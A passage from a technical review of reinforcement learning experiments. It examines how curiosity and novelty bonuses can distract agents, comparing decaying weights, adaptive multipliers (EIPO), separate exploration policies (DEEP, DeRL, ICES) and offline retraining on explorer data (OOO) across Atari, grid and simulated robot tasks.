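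Decay-RND scored 2,217 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, close to the rescaled constant-weight agent's 2,500. A schedule that went all the way to zero did worse. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which in theory protects the optimal policy, by lowering the weight of an RND bonus linearly to zero over the first half of training. Over 20 runs, the agents did well at first, but their average score fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. They ended below constant-weight RND, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). With task rewards this rare, the agents apparently still needed the bonus to maintain the skills that earned points.

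The paper's own method keeps the bonus on until the end. It compares the agent's estimates of future task reward and future bonus, and cuts the bonus when it would make an inferior action look better than the task reward justifies. The most successful version phased this correction in because the estimates are unreliable early in training. That version scored higher than constant-weight RND (p = 0.038).

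The good start under PIES may have had little to do with fading. The experimenters began with a weight of 1, the default from the original RND work, and they suspect that this was too high. If so, the schedule would have passed through better values on its way to zero. Their own method learned faster when they started it at half the usual weight, which supports this explanation. To distinguish the benefit of fading from the benefit of a smaller bonus, an experiment also needs a group of agents with a smaller constant weight.

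A higher score after fading doesn't show that the agent has stopped seeking novelty either, because gains from better exploration early in training can outweigh the reward lost to useless detours later. None of these studies tested whether the trained agent would go to something new but useless.

The best schedule also varies with the task. Malomgré and Simoens, whose bonus rewards an agent for resembling an expert, compared decay rates on simulated walking robots. Slow decay suited two robots with fairly good expert recordings, while fast decay suited HalfCheetah, whose expert was poor. They could choose sensible rates because they knew how good each expert was, but an engineer adding a novelty bonus to a new task usually has no such information. In language-model training, *CDE* (2025) and *ICPO* (2025) report that every decaying schedule they compared beat a constant weight.

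*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) used evolutionary algorithms to search for the schedule. The agents solved two small grid tasks with keys and doors. They received the full task reward throughout, plus bonuses for three things: novelty, actions that changed the agent's own state, and being close to the goal. The algorithms proposed schedules for weighting the three bonuses over time, trained a new agent under each, and favoured the schedules whose agents earned the most task reward.

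Every evolved schedule started with novelty as the largest of the three weights. On the first task, three of the four also ended that way, but the best one shifted to closeness in the final third of training. Its agents averaged 0.744, against 0.668 for agents trained on task reward alone. On the second task, two schedules kept novelty dominant to the end, and their agents scored zero in seven of ten runs. The best schedule there moved from novelty to closeness, and its agents averaged 0.902, against 0.871 for task reward alone.

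This fits the idea that novelty should matter less later in training, but the evidence is weak. The gains over task reward alone are smaller than or similar to the typical variation between runs. The study also reports each weight as a share of the three weights' total, so novelty's share could fall while its actual weight stayed the same or rose. The size of the weights seems to matter, since two of the algorithms found schedules with the same shares on the second task, yet their agents averaged 0.902 and 0.755.

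### Adjusting the weight by results

Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a schedule at all. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), starts from a constraint. The agent may collect as much bonus as it likes, provided that it earns as much task reward as the best task-only policy. With V for expected task return and C for expected bonus total, as before, the problem is to

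maximise V(π) + λC(π), subject to V(π) = V(π*)

where π is the mixed policy, trained on both rewards, and π* is the best policy for the task alone.

EIPO turns the constraint into a penalty. It subtracts α times the shortfall V(π*) − V(π), where α is a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts during training. Since V(π*) doesn't depend on what the mixed policy does, the mixed policy in effect maximises

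(1 + α)V(π) + λC(π)

Dividing by 1 + α gives the mixed objective with a bonus weight of λ/(1 + α). The bonus has two-thirds of its original weight at the starting value of α = 0.5 and a tenth at α = 9.

No one knows V(π*) in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses its return as a substitute. α rises when the mixed policy earns less task reward than this second policy and falls when it earns more, and a higher α gives the bonus less influence. Because the second policy is still learning, the mixed policy can meet the constraint while both are far from optimal.

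Running both policies in the environment all the time would require twice as much data, so EIPO alternates between two stages:

- The mixed policy acts, and the task policy learns from the resulting data.
- The task policy acts, and the mixed policy learns from the resulting data. At the end of this stage, the algorithm updates α.

Training switches stages when the current one stops bringing improvement. Chen's team found that switching at every iteration hurt performance, probably because neither policy had enough time to learn. The two policies must stay similar to learn from each other's data, so EIPO limits how far each update can move them apart. Because they share most of their network, training one could degrade the other, so each keeps training on its own objective in both stages.

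The team first tested EIPO on a small map based on their corridor example. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each step it spent at the goal, at the top of the map. Red dots appeared in new random positions in the bottom corridor at the start of each episode, so the corridor never became fully familiar. RND agents went after the dots and earned less task reward than agents trained without a bonus. EIPO agents earned the most, slightly more than the agents without a bonus, which may have missed the goal in some runs. EIPO's multiplier fell for about the first half-million steps, which strengthened the bonus while the agent searched. It levelled off when the agent found the goal and rose after about a million steps.

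The main test covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs of each method per game. For each game, Chen and colleagues measured the probability that a random run of one method outscores a random run of another, then averaged this probability over all games. A value of 0.5 means neither method has an advantage.

| Comparison | Probability of a higher score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RND against task reward alone | 0.49 | 0.46 to 0.52 |
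| EIPO against task reward alone | 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.67 |
| EIPO against Decay-RND | 0.59 | |

Over many games, a constant-weight RND bonus gives no overall advantage, which agrees with what Ali Taïga's team found using a different learning algorithm. EIPO does give an overall advantage, although a task-only run still outscores it about a third of the time. The measure is how often a method wins, regardless of the margin.

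Chen and colleagues tried five constant values of λ for RND on six games, and no value worked consistently. They report that EIPO still did better than RND when λ was chosen separately for each game, which suggests that EIPO gains something from changing the weight during training.

In most games, α rose over time, so the bonus lost influence much as it would under a decay schedule. In some games, α fell late in training, which gave the bonus more influence. On *Carnival*, the score jumped near the end as α dropped, and EIPO finished with 5,534 points, compared with 4,791 for Decay-RND. Chen's team conclude that some games need more exploration late in training, when a fixed schedule would have reduced the bonus to its minimum. But the update rule also lowers α whenever the mixed policy earns more task reward than the task policy, so the jump in score may have caused the drop in α rather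 than resulted from it.

EIPO also never switches the bonus off, because λ/(1 + α) stays above zero for any finite α. When the team replaced RND with ICM, EIPO did poorly on the driving game *Enduro*, where the ICM bonus conflicted sharply with the task. They attribute this result to EIPO's inability to remove the bonus's influence completely. The Atari scores come from the last hundred episodes of training, when the mixed policy was still learning from the bonus, so they don't measure how the agent would behave without it.

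Nguyen and Nguyen use a small network to set the bonus weight based on the current state. They train the network to make the weighted bonus correlate with the task reward the agent later collects, so novelty counts for more in states that tend to come before success. They report faster and more stable learning than with fixed weights on a set of small grid tasks.

Before the agent has found any task reward, the bonus has nothing to correlate with, and the network can only keep its weights near their starting value. Once the agent succeeds, the method can increase the bonus along the successful routes rather than fade it out. It also keeps every weight above a fixed positive minimum, so the final policy has still trained with a nonzero bonus.

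## Experiments with two policies trained side by side

A curiosity bonus that fades during training still shapes the task policy until its weight reaches zero. Training a separate exploration policy alongside the task policy avoids this, because the task policy learns from the exploration policy's data using only the task reward. After training, engineers keep the task policy and discard the exploration policy. Whitney and colleagues and Schäfer and colleagues independently developed versions of this design, which differ in which policy acts during training.

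### Acting on both policies at once

Whitney's version is called Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies (DEEP). Its explorer trains on the bonus alone and ignores the task reward. During training, DEEP multiplies the probabilities that the two policies give to each action, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(a | s) ∝ π_task(a | s) × π_explore(a | s)

Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the explorer gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. DEEP samples actions in proportion to the products of these probabilities, which are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06, so it takes the middle action 43% of the time and each of the others 29%. If the task policy later gives the first action a probability of 0.99 and each of the others 0.005, DEEP takes the first action 96% of the time, even though the explorer still gives the third the highest probability.

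For robots, which have a continuous range of possible movements, DEEP draws 64 candidate actions from the task policy and chooses among them using the explorer's probabilities. The robot is therefore unlikely to take an action that the task policy almost never proposes. This keeps the data relevant to the task, but the approach works only if the task policy stays fairly random. Whitney's team trained the task policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied.

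The separation also lets the explorer learn faster, using updates so aggressive that they could ruin a policy that also had to do the task. A count bonus falls with every visit, but a standard agent that updates its policy only between episodes tends to go to the most novel state and stay there for the rest of the episode. DEEP updates its explorer at every step with a high learning rate, and recalculates old bonuses from the current counts. It also values an untried action as if it led to an unbroken series of new places. That value is 100 when γ is 0.99 and each new place gives a bonus of 1.

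To test for distraction, Whitney's team used a 40-by-40 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. They gave every learner 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy, so none had to discover the goal. Plain Q-learning soon found the best route and followed it in every training episode. An agent trained on the mixed objective kept exploring instead of settling on the route. DEEP explored far more than the mixed agent while gathering data, yet its task policy learned the route as fast as plain Q-learning did.

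The mixed agent's detours are unusually direct evidence that an active curiosity bonus can distract an agent, because lack of data can't explain them. The grid has 1,600 cells, so there was nearly always a less familiar cell to visit. But the bonus stayed on throughout, so the experiment did not test what happens when it is removed.

Two experiments in a simulated corridor show that results depend heavily on where the explorer looks. The first corridor had a reward of up to 0.1 near the start and a reward of 1.0 at the far end. Plain SAC settled for the nearer reward, while DEEP found it and then moved on to the larger one. Whitney's team designed the second corridor to defeat their own method. Its goal was tiny and close to the start, where small random movements soon reach it but an explorer heading for new territory can easily miss it. DEEP found this goal later than SAC did, but was not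 left with a lasting preference for novelty.

### Robot tasks with and without hard exploration

Whitney's team then took four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. The robots had to catch a ball in a cup, reach a target with a jointed arm, turn a spinner with a finger, and walk. The original tasks need little exploration because many episodes start in or near rewarding positions, and the walking task also rewards partial progress. The team therefore made a harder version of each. In the harder walking task, for example, the robot starts on the floor and earns its speed reward only at or above the target speed.

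The researchers trained each method eight times per task. On the original tasks, adding a bonus to SAC's reward made it significantly worse on two and no better on the others, even though they had chosen the best of four bonus weights. DEEP did as well as SAC or slightly better on all four. On the harder versions, SAC with the bonus beat plain SAC on two tasks and lost to it on two, while DEEP learned much faster than plain SAC and gave the best results overall.

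DEEP differs from the mixed agent in several ways, so its whole lead can't be credited to the separation. The team also tried an agent that kept two value functions, one for each reward, but trained a single policy to maximise their sum. It did worse than the ordinary mixed agent on every task, so separate value estimates don't help when one policy has to serve both rewards. The team did not test a mixed agent with DEEP's fast explorer updates on these robots, so faster exploration may explain part of DEEP's lead on the harder tasks. On the original tasks, where exploration matters little, the separation is the more likely reason that DEEP avoided the mixed agent's losses.

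### Learning from an explorer that acts alone

In Schäfer and colleagues' Decoupled RL (DeRL), the explorer chooses every action during training. It trains on the mixed objective, so it pursues both the task and novelty. The task policy learns from the resulting data and acts only during evaluation. The explorer always used A2C, with either a count bonus or ICM. The team tried A2C, PPO and a deep Q-network (DQN) for the task policy.

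Q-learning can use another policy's data directly, but A2C and PPO can't. They raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and their calculations assume that the learner chose those actions itself. DeRL corrects for this by multiplying each update by an importance weight:

weight = π_task(a | s) / π_explore(a | s)

If the task policy would take an action 60% of the time and the explorer takes it 10% of the time, the action is six times rarer in the data than it would be under the task policy, so each example gets a weight of six. If the probabilities are 90% and 0.1%, the weight is 900, and one unusual step can dominate an update. These weights correct for how often the explorer chose an action in a given state but not for how often it visited that state, so some distribution shift remains.

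Schäfer's team used the DeepSea grid in five sizes, from 10 to 30 cells wide. In Hallway, the goal was 10, 20 or 30 cells from the start, with either no cells or an equal number beyond it. Hallway is a better test of the separation because exploring there conflicts with staying at the goal. A high score in DeepSea doesn't distinguish a novelty-seeking policy from a task policy.

The scores in the Hallway task with ten cells on each side even give some idea of what an agent did. An episode lasts 20 steps, and each step costs 0.01 unless the agent moves left:

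| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
| Walk to the goal and stay there | 1.80 |
| Walk to the goal, then pace between it and the next cell | 0.85 |
| Walk right for the whole episode, past the goal | 0.80 |
| Move left for the whole episode | 0.00 |

### Where separation helped and where it hurt

Some decoupled agents reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best single-policy agents in the 24-cell DeepSea task and two of the larger Hallway tasks. But the team tried six decoupled combinations with five runs each, so a few good results could be luck. Results also varied erratically with task size. With a count bonus, decoupled PPO averaged 0.92 in the 14-cell DeepSea, −0.01 in the 20-cell version and 0.63 in the 24-cell version.

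The fairest comparison is between A2C and decoupled A2C with the same bonus. In DeepSea, the decoupled agent had a lower average return in seven out of ten comparisons and a higher one in only one. In Hallway, it had a higher average return in seven out of twelve and a lower one in three. In the remaining comparisons, the two agents' averages were within 0.01 of each other. This is roughly what we should expect if separation helps mainly when exploration conflicts with the task. In DeepSea, the explorer is already heading toward the reward, so a second policy gains little and has to learn from data the explorer collected.

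The largest of these DeepSea losses with a count bonus were in the 20-cell and 14-cell tasks. In the 14-cell task, single-policy A2C averaged a return of 0.94 over 100 evaluations spread across training, while decoupled A2C averaged 0.65. Both agents reached the best possible return of 0.99 at their peak, so the decoupled agent could learn the right policy but took longer to do so or kept losing it.

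Separating the policies made the most difference when the bonus was too large. The next table shows average returns with a count bonus in the ten-cell DeepSea and in the Hallway with ten cells on each side.

| Bonus weight λ | DeepSea, A2C | DeepSea, decoupled A2C | Hallway, A2C | Hallway, decoupled A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
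| 10 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.58 | −0.09 | 0.80 |

With λ at 100, the single policy usually failed to reach the Hallway goal, but the task policy reached it consistently. Since both methods used the same bonus and the same kind of explorer, this is good evidence that separation blocks the direct effect of an active bonus.

The 0.80 also suggests that the bonus may still influence the task policy through the data. An agent earns exactly that score by walking right for the whole episode, past the goal and into the empty cells. Other routes could average the same, so the scores alone don't show which one the agent took. But an explorer with such a large bonus would record many walks into the empty cells and few long stops at the goal. A task policy trained on that data could easily miss the reward for staying. It would then have little reason to turn round, because walking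 on scores only 0.05 less than pacing.

At the smallest weight, the decoupled agent scored 0.17 in Hallway, compared with 0.67 for the single policy. Its explorer was the same kind of agent as the single policy, which reached the goal in most runs, so the task policy probably failed to learn from an explorer that was doing reasonably well. The cause may be the importance weights or the use of data collected by another policy.

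Decoupled DQN failed in Hallway at the standard weight of λ = 1, averaging close to zero or below in all six tasks, although it was among the best methods in DeepSea. When λ was raised to 10 in the Hallway task with ten cells on each side, the five runs averaged 1.60 at the best of the 100 evaluations, so most of them must have stayed at the goal. No other method in this comparison did as well. Over all of training, though, the same agents averaged only 0.04, so they did not keep the behaviour.

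Other agents also learned to stay at the goal in a minority of runs. In the largest Hallway task, decoupled A2C with ICM averaged 1.69 at its best evaluation. An agent scores 3.40 by staying at the goal and 0.55 by pacing, so this average fits two runs that stayed and three that paced. The equivalent single-policy agent averaged 1.09, which fits one run that stayed. Separation may have helped, but one extra success in five runs is weak evidence.

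### Keeping the two policies close

Schäfer's team suspected that distribution shift was making the task policy unstable. In the 14-cell DeepSea, the importance weights swung widely during training, and some of the swings coincided with sudden drops in return. Limiting the weights with Retrace, a standard method, gave similar results. This makes sense if part of the problem is which states the explorer visits, because limiting the weights cannot supply missing data.

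The team then widened the gap between the policies by training the explorer on the bonus alone, as DEEP does. In the ten-cell DeepSea, the task policy still learned to solve the task, even though the explorer never earned high returns. In the Hallway task with 20 cells on each side, the wider gap appeared to hurt the task policy. DEEP may avoid some of this problem because its task policy helps choose the actions, so the data includes more of the situations that the task policy would meet.

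DeRL's remedy is a penalty for disagreement between the policies. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For the task policy, the penalty in a given state is

κ × average of [log π_task(a | s) − log π_explore(a | s)]

where the average is over the task policy's own actions and κ sets the strength. The penalty is zero when the policies agree and becomes large when the task policy favours actions that the explorer almost never takes. A matching penalty can hold the explorer close to the task policy. With well-chosen strengths, the penalties kept the policies similar and made returns less variable in both DeepSea and Hallway, even when the explorer trained only on the bonus.

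But a task policy that has to resemble an explorer may also pick up its habits. A calculation for a single state shows how. Let A(a) be the advantage of action a, meaning how much better it is for the task than the policy's average action. If we hold these advantages and the explorer fixed, the policy with the best balance of task value and penalty is

π_task(a) ∝ π_explore(a) × exp(A(a) / κ)

This is a product of two terms, as in DEEP, but DEEP uses its product only to gather data, while here the product is the deployed policy. With κ = 0.1, an advantage larger by 1 multiplies an action's relative probability by about 22,000, so the task easily outweighs the explorer's action probabilities. An advantage larger by 0.01 multiplies it by only 1.1. If two actions are equally good for the task and the explorer takes the more novel one nine times in ten, the task policy will too, so it will prefer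 novelty even though it never trained on the bonus.

Some of Schäfer's results would fit such a leak. In the ten-cell DeepSea with λ = 10, penalties of strength 0.1 on both policies lowered the task policy's average return from 0.93 to 0.74, and to 0.44 when the explorer trained on the bonus alone. When each visit added only 0.01 to the count, which kept the bonus high, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.15 with the mixed-objective explorer. However, the team applied both penalties at once in these tests, so the explorer may instead have searched less well because it had to stay near a task policy that had learned little.

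Hallway would be the better place to look for a leak, but the penalty on the task policy was a thousand times weaker there, at 0.0001. In the single-state calculation, a 0.01 difference in task value outweighs the explorer's preferences at that strength. The penalty made little difference to most of the Hallway results. The experiments therefore tested the strong penalty only where seeking novelty helps the agent reach its goal. Penalising only the explorer avoids this risk because it leaves the task policy's objective unchanged.

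### A decoupled agent on Atari

Chen and colleagues penalised only the explorer when they adapted DeRL for comparison with EIPO. EIPO also keeps its two policies similar, and they wanted to know whether similarity alone could explain its results. For the adapted agent, Decoupled-RND, they used RND instead of a count bonus or ICM, trained the policies with PPO, and rescaled the task rewards. The penalty for differences between the policies was always on, with a weight of 1 in the published formula. Schäfer and colleagues used no penalty in their main comparisons and a weight of 0.1 in their DeepSea tests.

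The decoupled agent's results look very poor on the 30 games where RND had outscored PPO without a bonus. Chen's team normalised the scores so that a random player scores 0 and PPO trained on task reward alone scores 1. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 384.57 (85.57 to 756.69) | 1.22 (1.17 to 1.26) |
| RND with rescaled task rewards | 427.08 (86.53 to 851.52) | 1.05 (1.02 to 1.14) |
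| Decoupled-RND | 1.54 (1.09 to 2.12) | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.06) |
| EIPO | 435.56 (109.45 to 874.88) | 1.13 (1.06 to 1.23) |

Nearly all of the gap in the means comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where PPO averaged 0.2 points, RND averaged 2,280 and the decoupled agent scored zero. RND's normalised score there is about 11,400, which adds about 380 to its mean over 30 games. If PPO had averaged 2 points, RND's overall mean would have been about 40. RND's interval is wide because its mean depends so heavily on this one game, but it doesn't overlap with the decoupled agent's interval, so the difference is real.

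The medians better represent a typical game. By median, the decoupled agent did no better than PPO without a bonus, while RND did somewhat better. The choice of games also favours RND, because Chen's team selected games where it had succeeded. The closest comparison is with the rescaled version of RND, on which they built the decoupled agent. Rescaled RND had a median of 1.05 and the decoupled agent had 1.00, with overlapping intervals.

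Scores on individual games show that the decoupled agent could both explore and avoid distraction. In *Venture*, where rewards are also hard to find, it scored 1,439, compared with 1,150 for RND and 102 for PPO. In *James Bond*, where the bonus had hurt plain RND, it scored 14,996, although rescaled RND also did well there. In *Star Gunner*, it scored 42,300, about two and a half times rescaled RND's score and twice PPO's. But it scored only 1.9 in *Boxing*, where rescaled RND and PPO both reached about 80. Over all 61 games, it was no more likely than rescaled RND to beat PPO.

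The closeness penalty may have caused the failure on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Before an agent finds any reward, its task policy has nothing to learn from and may stay close to random. An explorer tied to that policy would also act more randomly, and random actions rarely make progress in this game. The success in *Venture* is some evidence against this explanation, although PPO found some reward there even without a bonus. Chen's team did not test the explanation by running the decoupled agent without the penalty. Their result therefore shows that this adaptation of DeRL explores unreliably, but it is much weaker evidence against training two policies in general.

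### Separate explorers for teams of agents

According to Schäfer and colleagues, other researchers had used separate policies for agents that must adapt quickly to new tasks and for teams of agents that explore together. *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later introduced ICES, a method for tasks in which several players share one reward. ICES explicitly discards its exploration policies.

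ICES gives each player its own explorer and its own bonus. A learned model predicts what will happen next, once with the player's action as an input and once without it. The bonus is the KL divergence between the two predictions, so it rewards actions that affect what happens next rather than visits to places the player hasn't seen. During training, each player takes its explorer's action with a fixed probability and its task policy's best action otherwise. The task policies learn by Q-learning from the team's reward alone, and ICES uses only these networks after training.

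This arrangement lets the explorers see the state of the whole game, while each task policy sees only its own player's view. In a test on the strategy game *StarCraft*, ICES won about 60% of games. When Li and colleagues hid the overall state from the explorers but kept the two sets of policies, it won only about 20%. Much of ICES's success on that task therefore came from letting the explorers see the overall state. A single policy couldn't have done the same, because it would still have needed that information after training, when the players don't have it.

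Merging the two sets of policies made the results even worse, both in *StarCraft* and in a football simulation. But the merged version also summed the players' bonuses into a single team reward, which made it harder for each player to learn which part of the reward came from its own actions. This difficulty may have contributed as much to the drop in performance as the loss of a separate task policy.

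## Experiments that retrain a policy on the explorer's data

A task policy that trains alongside an explorer has to learn from an unfinished record while the explorer keeps changing. Engineers can avoid both problems by waiting until exploration is over and then training a new policy on everything the explorer collected. Mark and colleagues built a method around this step, which they call Offline-to-Online-to-Offline reinforcement learning (OOO). Offline means learning from a fixed record, and online means learning while acting. OOO has three stages:

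- The explorer trains on any existing recordings, such as demonstrations of the task. It maximises the mixed objective, with RND as the bonus.
- The explorer acts in the environment for a fixed number of steps and keeps training on the mixed objective.
- A new policy with fresh random weights trains on all the recordings, old and new, using only the task reward. This is the deployed policy.

The last stage needs no further steps in the environment, but it needs a lot of computation. In one version of OOO, each new policy took 2 million training updates.

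### Why the new policy has to be pessimistic

Q-learning updates each estimate using the highest-valued action in the next state, even if the record contains no example of that action. Suppose the best possible return is 1, but the network estimates 5 for an action that nobody has tried. An agent that is still acting would soon try it, get a lower return and correct the estimate. An agent learning from a fixed record can't do this, so its updates copy the 5 back to earlier states and the finished policy steers toward the untried action.

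Offline methods guard against this by being pessimistic about actions with little data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the basic form:

estimate(s, a) = recorded reward + value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

The penalty Γ grows with uncertainty about the action, so it is an exploration bonus with the sign reversed. Suppose one action has averaged 0.8 over 400 tries and another has averaged 1.0 over four. Adding a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of tries, gives 0.85 and 1.5, so an explorer picks the rarely tried action. Subtracting 1/√n instead gives 0.75 and 0.5, so a pessimistic policy picks the familiar one. Such a policy learns to avoid whatever is rare in the data.

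Pessimism also greatly reduces how much the explorer has to cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) measures coverage by comparing how often a policy would take each action in each state with how often the record contains it. The largest of these ratios is the policy's coverage number. Without pessimism, a learner's guaranteed error grows with √(C/n), where C is the largest coverage number of any policy the learner could choose and n is the number of recorded steps. If a task consists of 20 two-way choices that each lead to a new place, C is at least 2²⁰, or about a million, whatever the explorer does. A pessimistic learner can compete with the best policy that the data cover, so the explorer needs to cover only one good policy well.

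Mark's team mostly used implicit Q-learning (IQL), which is cautious in a different way because it never uses an estimate for an unrecorded action. It learns a value for each state that is close to the value of the best recorded action. In the maze tasks, underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, so a state with two equally common actions worth 0 and 1 gets a value of 0.9 rather than the average of 0.5.

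IQL then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. The ideal result is

π(a | s) ∝ π_data(a | s) × exp(A(a) / T)

where π_data is the share of recorded choices that went to action a, A(a) is how much better the action is than the state's value, and T controls how strongly quality counts. The formula has the same shape as the one for DeRL's penalised task policy, so the explorer's habits could leak into the new policy in the same way. Discounting limits the problem, because most detours delay the reward and so count as worse. Mark and colleagues did not test for such a leak.

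### Finding a path the explorer never took

The earlier wall example shows how a policy can do better than the explorer that supplied its data. A point moves across a plane towards a goal that gives a reward of 1. Based on the paper's coordinates, the demonstrated route over the wall is about 2.0 units long, while the route under it is about 1.1.

Without a bonus, IQL explored only near the demonstrations and kept going over the wall. Mark's team then added a count bonus with a weight of 5, so that an untried action earned a bonus about five times the goal's reward. The bonus shrank to the size of the goal's reward only after the agent had repeated the action about 25 times. This explorer covered much more of the plane and sometimes reached the goal by going under the wall, but it kept leaving for unvisited areas and did worse at the task than IQL without a bonus. At this weight, the policy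 that maximizes the task reward plus the bonus doesn't try to reach the goal at all.

A new policy trained on the same record, with the task reward alone, found the best path because the recorded journeys cross. Suppose one journey goes under the wall and then wanders off, while another crosses its path and continues to the goal. The crossing point gets a high value because the second journey reached the goal from there, and the updates carry this value back along the first journey to the start. The policy can then follow the first journey to the crossing point and the second from there to the goal, even if no single journey took the whole route.

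### Results on simulated robots

The main tests used six standard tasks. In three, a simulated hand manipulated objects, and in the other three a robot arm did a series of kitchen jobs. The team ran OOO with IQL and with Cal-QL, another cautious method that lowers its estimates for actions outside the data. Cal-QL had only 250,000 steps of interaction, because it nearly solved the tasks when given the usual one to four million. The table shows normalised scores averaged over five runs.

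| Task | IQL | OOO with IQL | Cal-QL | OOO with Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, relocate | 23 | 61 | 11.7 | 25.6 |
| Hand, door | 84 | 94 | 87.2 | 90.8 |
| Hand, pen | 97 | 97 | 74 | 96.4 |
| Kitchen, partial | 85 | 99 | 85 | 71.6 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 63 | 85 | 70.5 | 69 |
| Kitchen, complete | 48 | 70 | 65.3 | 96.5 |
| Average | 66.7 | 84.3 | 65.6 | 75 |

OOO clearly made one result worse, lowering Cal-QL's score on the partial kitchen task from 85 to 71.6. Mark and colleagues do not explain the drop. It may depend on the short budget, since OOO with Cal-QL averaged almost 99% success across the kitchen tasks with the full four million steps.

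Plain IQL and Cal-QL had no bonus, so OOO's gains in these averages may come from better exploration, from keeping the bonus out of the final policy, or both. To separate these effects, the team tested IQL with an RND bonus and no retraining. The bonus usually helped, but it lowered the score on the relocate task. A new policy trained on the same agent's data could do better than that agent, both where the bonus had helped and where it had hurt.

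Two locomotion tasks with sparse rewards and no demonstrations allow a more direct comparison. RLPD, an online learner, never reached the goal without a bonus. With an RND bonus, it succeeded 37% of the time with a two-legged runner and 18% with a four-legged robot. Training a new policy on the explorer's data raised these rates to 98% and 48%, though the four-legged results varied widely between runs. Some of the new policies reached the goal even though the explorer's policy never did.

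Retraining a separate policy also lets engineers rebalance the data without changing the explorer's training. Successful steps were rare in the record for these tasks, so Mark's team showed them to the new policy more often than they occurred. The team's separate tests found that this could make retraining more effective, so some of the improvement may have come from rebalancing.

The team also made three tasks harder by removing parts of the demonstrations. In one, every recording stopped when the hand had barely grasped a hammer, before it hit the nail. OOO raised IQL's score on that task from 6 to 104, and its average over the three tasks from 44.3 to 114. On a maze task with missing data, however, OOO scored 217, while a single policy trained on the mixed objective with TD3, a standard off-policy method for controlling robots, scored 233. A policy can therefore sometimes do well with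 the bonus still in its objective.

### Separating the bonus from the fresh start

Mark's team measured the RND bonus during training on the relocate task and in a maze for a four-legged robot. The bonus didn't fall to zero in either, and it rose in the maze, so the explorer was still earning a bonus at the end of its allotted steps. The robot may have been reaching new areas, but the bonus may also have stayed high because the team rescaled it using running averages and trained the predictor on only a quarter of the experience.

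The new policy may have done better for reasons other than the bonus. A network that has trained heavily on early experience can become worse at learning from later experience, a problem called primacy bias. A new network starts without that earlier training, whether or not its reward includes a bonus.

To separate the two explanations, the team trained another new policy on the explorer's data but left the bonus in its reward. They stopped updating the RND predictor, so each recorded situation kept the bonus it had at that point in exploration. This policy had the same data and fresh start as the OOO policy but did substantially worse, which shows that keeping the bonus in the reward can harm the final policy even when the data are sufficient to train a better one.

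The control is strong evidence about the effects of an active bonus, but not about behaviour that persists after a bonus is removed, because neither policy was trained with a bonus that was later removed. It also measured only task performance, so it doesn't show whether the policy trained with the bonus sought out rare situations.

In the maze for the four-legged robot, policies trained from scratch did significantly better than policies that continued from the previously retrained network. That network had also trained on task reward alone, so its disadvantage could not be a lingering effect of a novelty bonus. An experimenter who removes a bonus and continues training the same network could easily attribute this kind of disadvantage to the bonus.

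In another test, the explorer periodically continued from the newly trained task policy. This greatly improved the explorer's own scores but made little difference to the next retrained policy. An explorer's score can therefore be a poor measure of how useful its data is.

### When an ordinary learner is enough

Mark and colleagues also trained TD3 on the same data that IQL had used successfully, again without the bonus. TD3 failed to learn a useful policy for either the maze or the relocate task, and its value estimates grew out of control. They concluded that pessimism is essential in large environments.

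Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) had found almost the opposite in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*. Their explorers collected a million steps without task rewards, using one of eight exploration methods or random actions. The researchers then added task rewards to the data and trained several algorithms on it. Ordinary TD3 usually beat the three methods designed for offline learning. It nearly solved both standing and walking for a simulated two-legged robot, using the same dataset for both tasks.

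The best explanation is probably coverage. Varied data leaves fewer gaps where an ordinary learner can misjudge, while a cautious learner can produce a policy that stays too close to the behaviour of an explorer that was not trying to do the task. Plain imitation, the most extreme form of caution, failed on the exploratory data. TD3 with an added penalty for departing from recorded actions also struggled on that data, but it was the strongest method on data from an agent trained on the task.

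Mark's explorer pursued the task as well as novelty, but this alone can't explain why TD3 failed. Yarats and colleagues also tested data from a mixed-objective explorer, and ordinary TD3 still beat the version with the penalty. The mazes and the simulated hand may have been too large for the explorer to cover, or their sparse rewards may have made errors harder to correct. Varying coverage within one of these environments could test this.

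More novelty does not always produce better data. For a robot arm that had to reach a target, random actions produced better data than any of the curiosity methods, which sent the arm to unrewarding positions outside its workspace. For the two-legged robot and a simulated runner, datasets with only 25% exploratory data were nearly as good for learning a new task as fully exploratory ones.

### Learning from another agent's experience

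A retrained policy can fail even when the data was collected without a curiosity bonus. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of identical Q-learning networks from different random starting weights. In each pair, the active network chose the actions, while the passive one trained on the same examples in the same order but never acted. Across 57 Atari games, the passive network generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two networks' highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of the situations in the data, on average.

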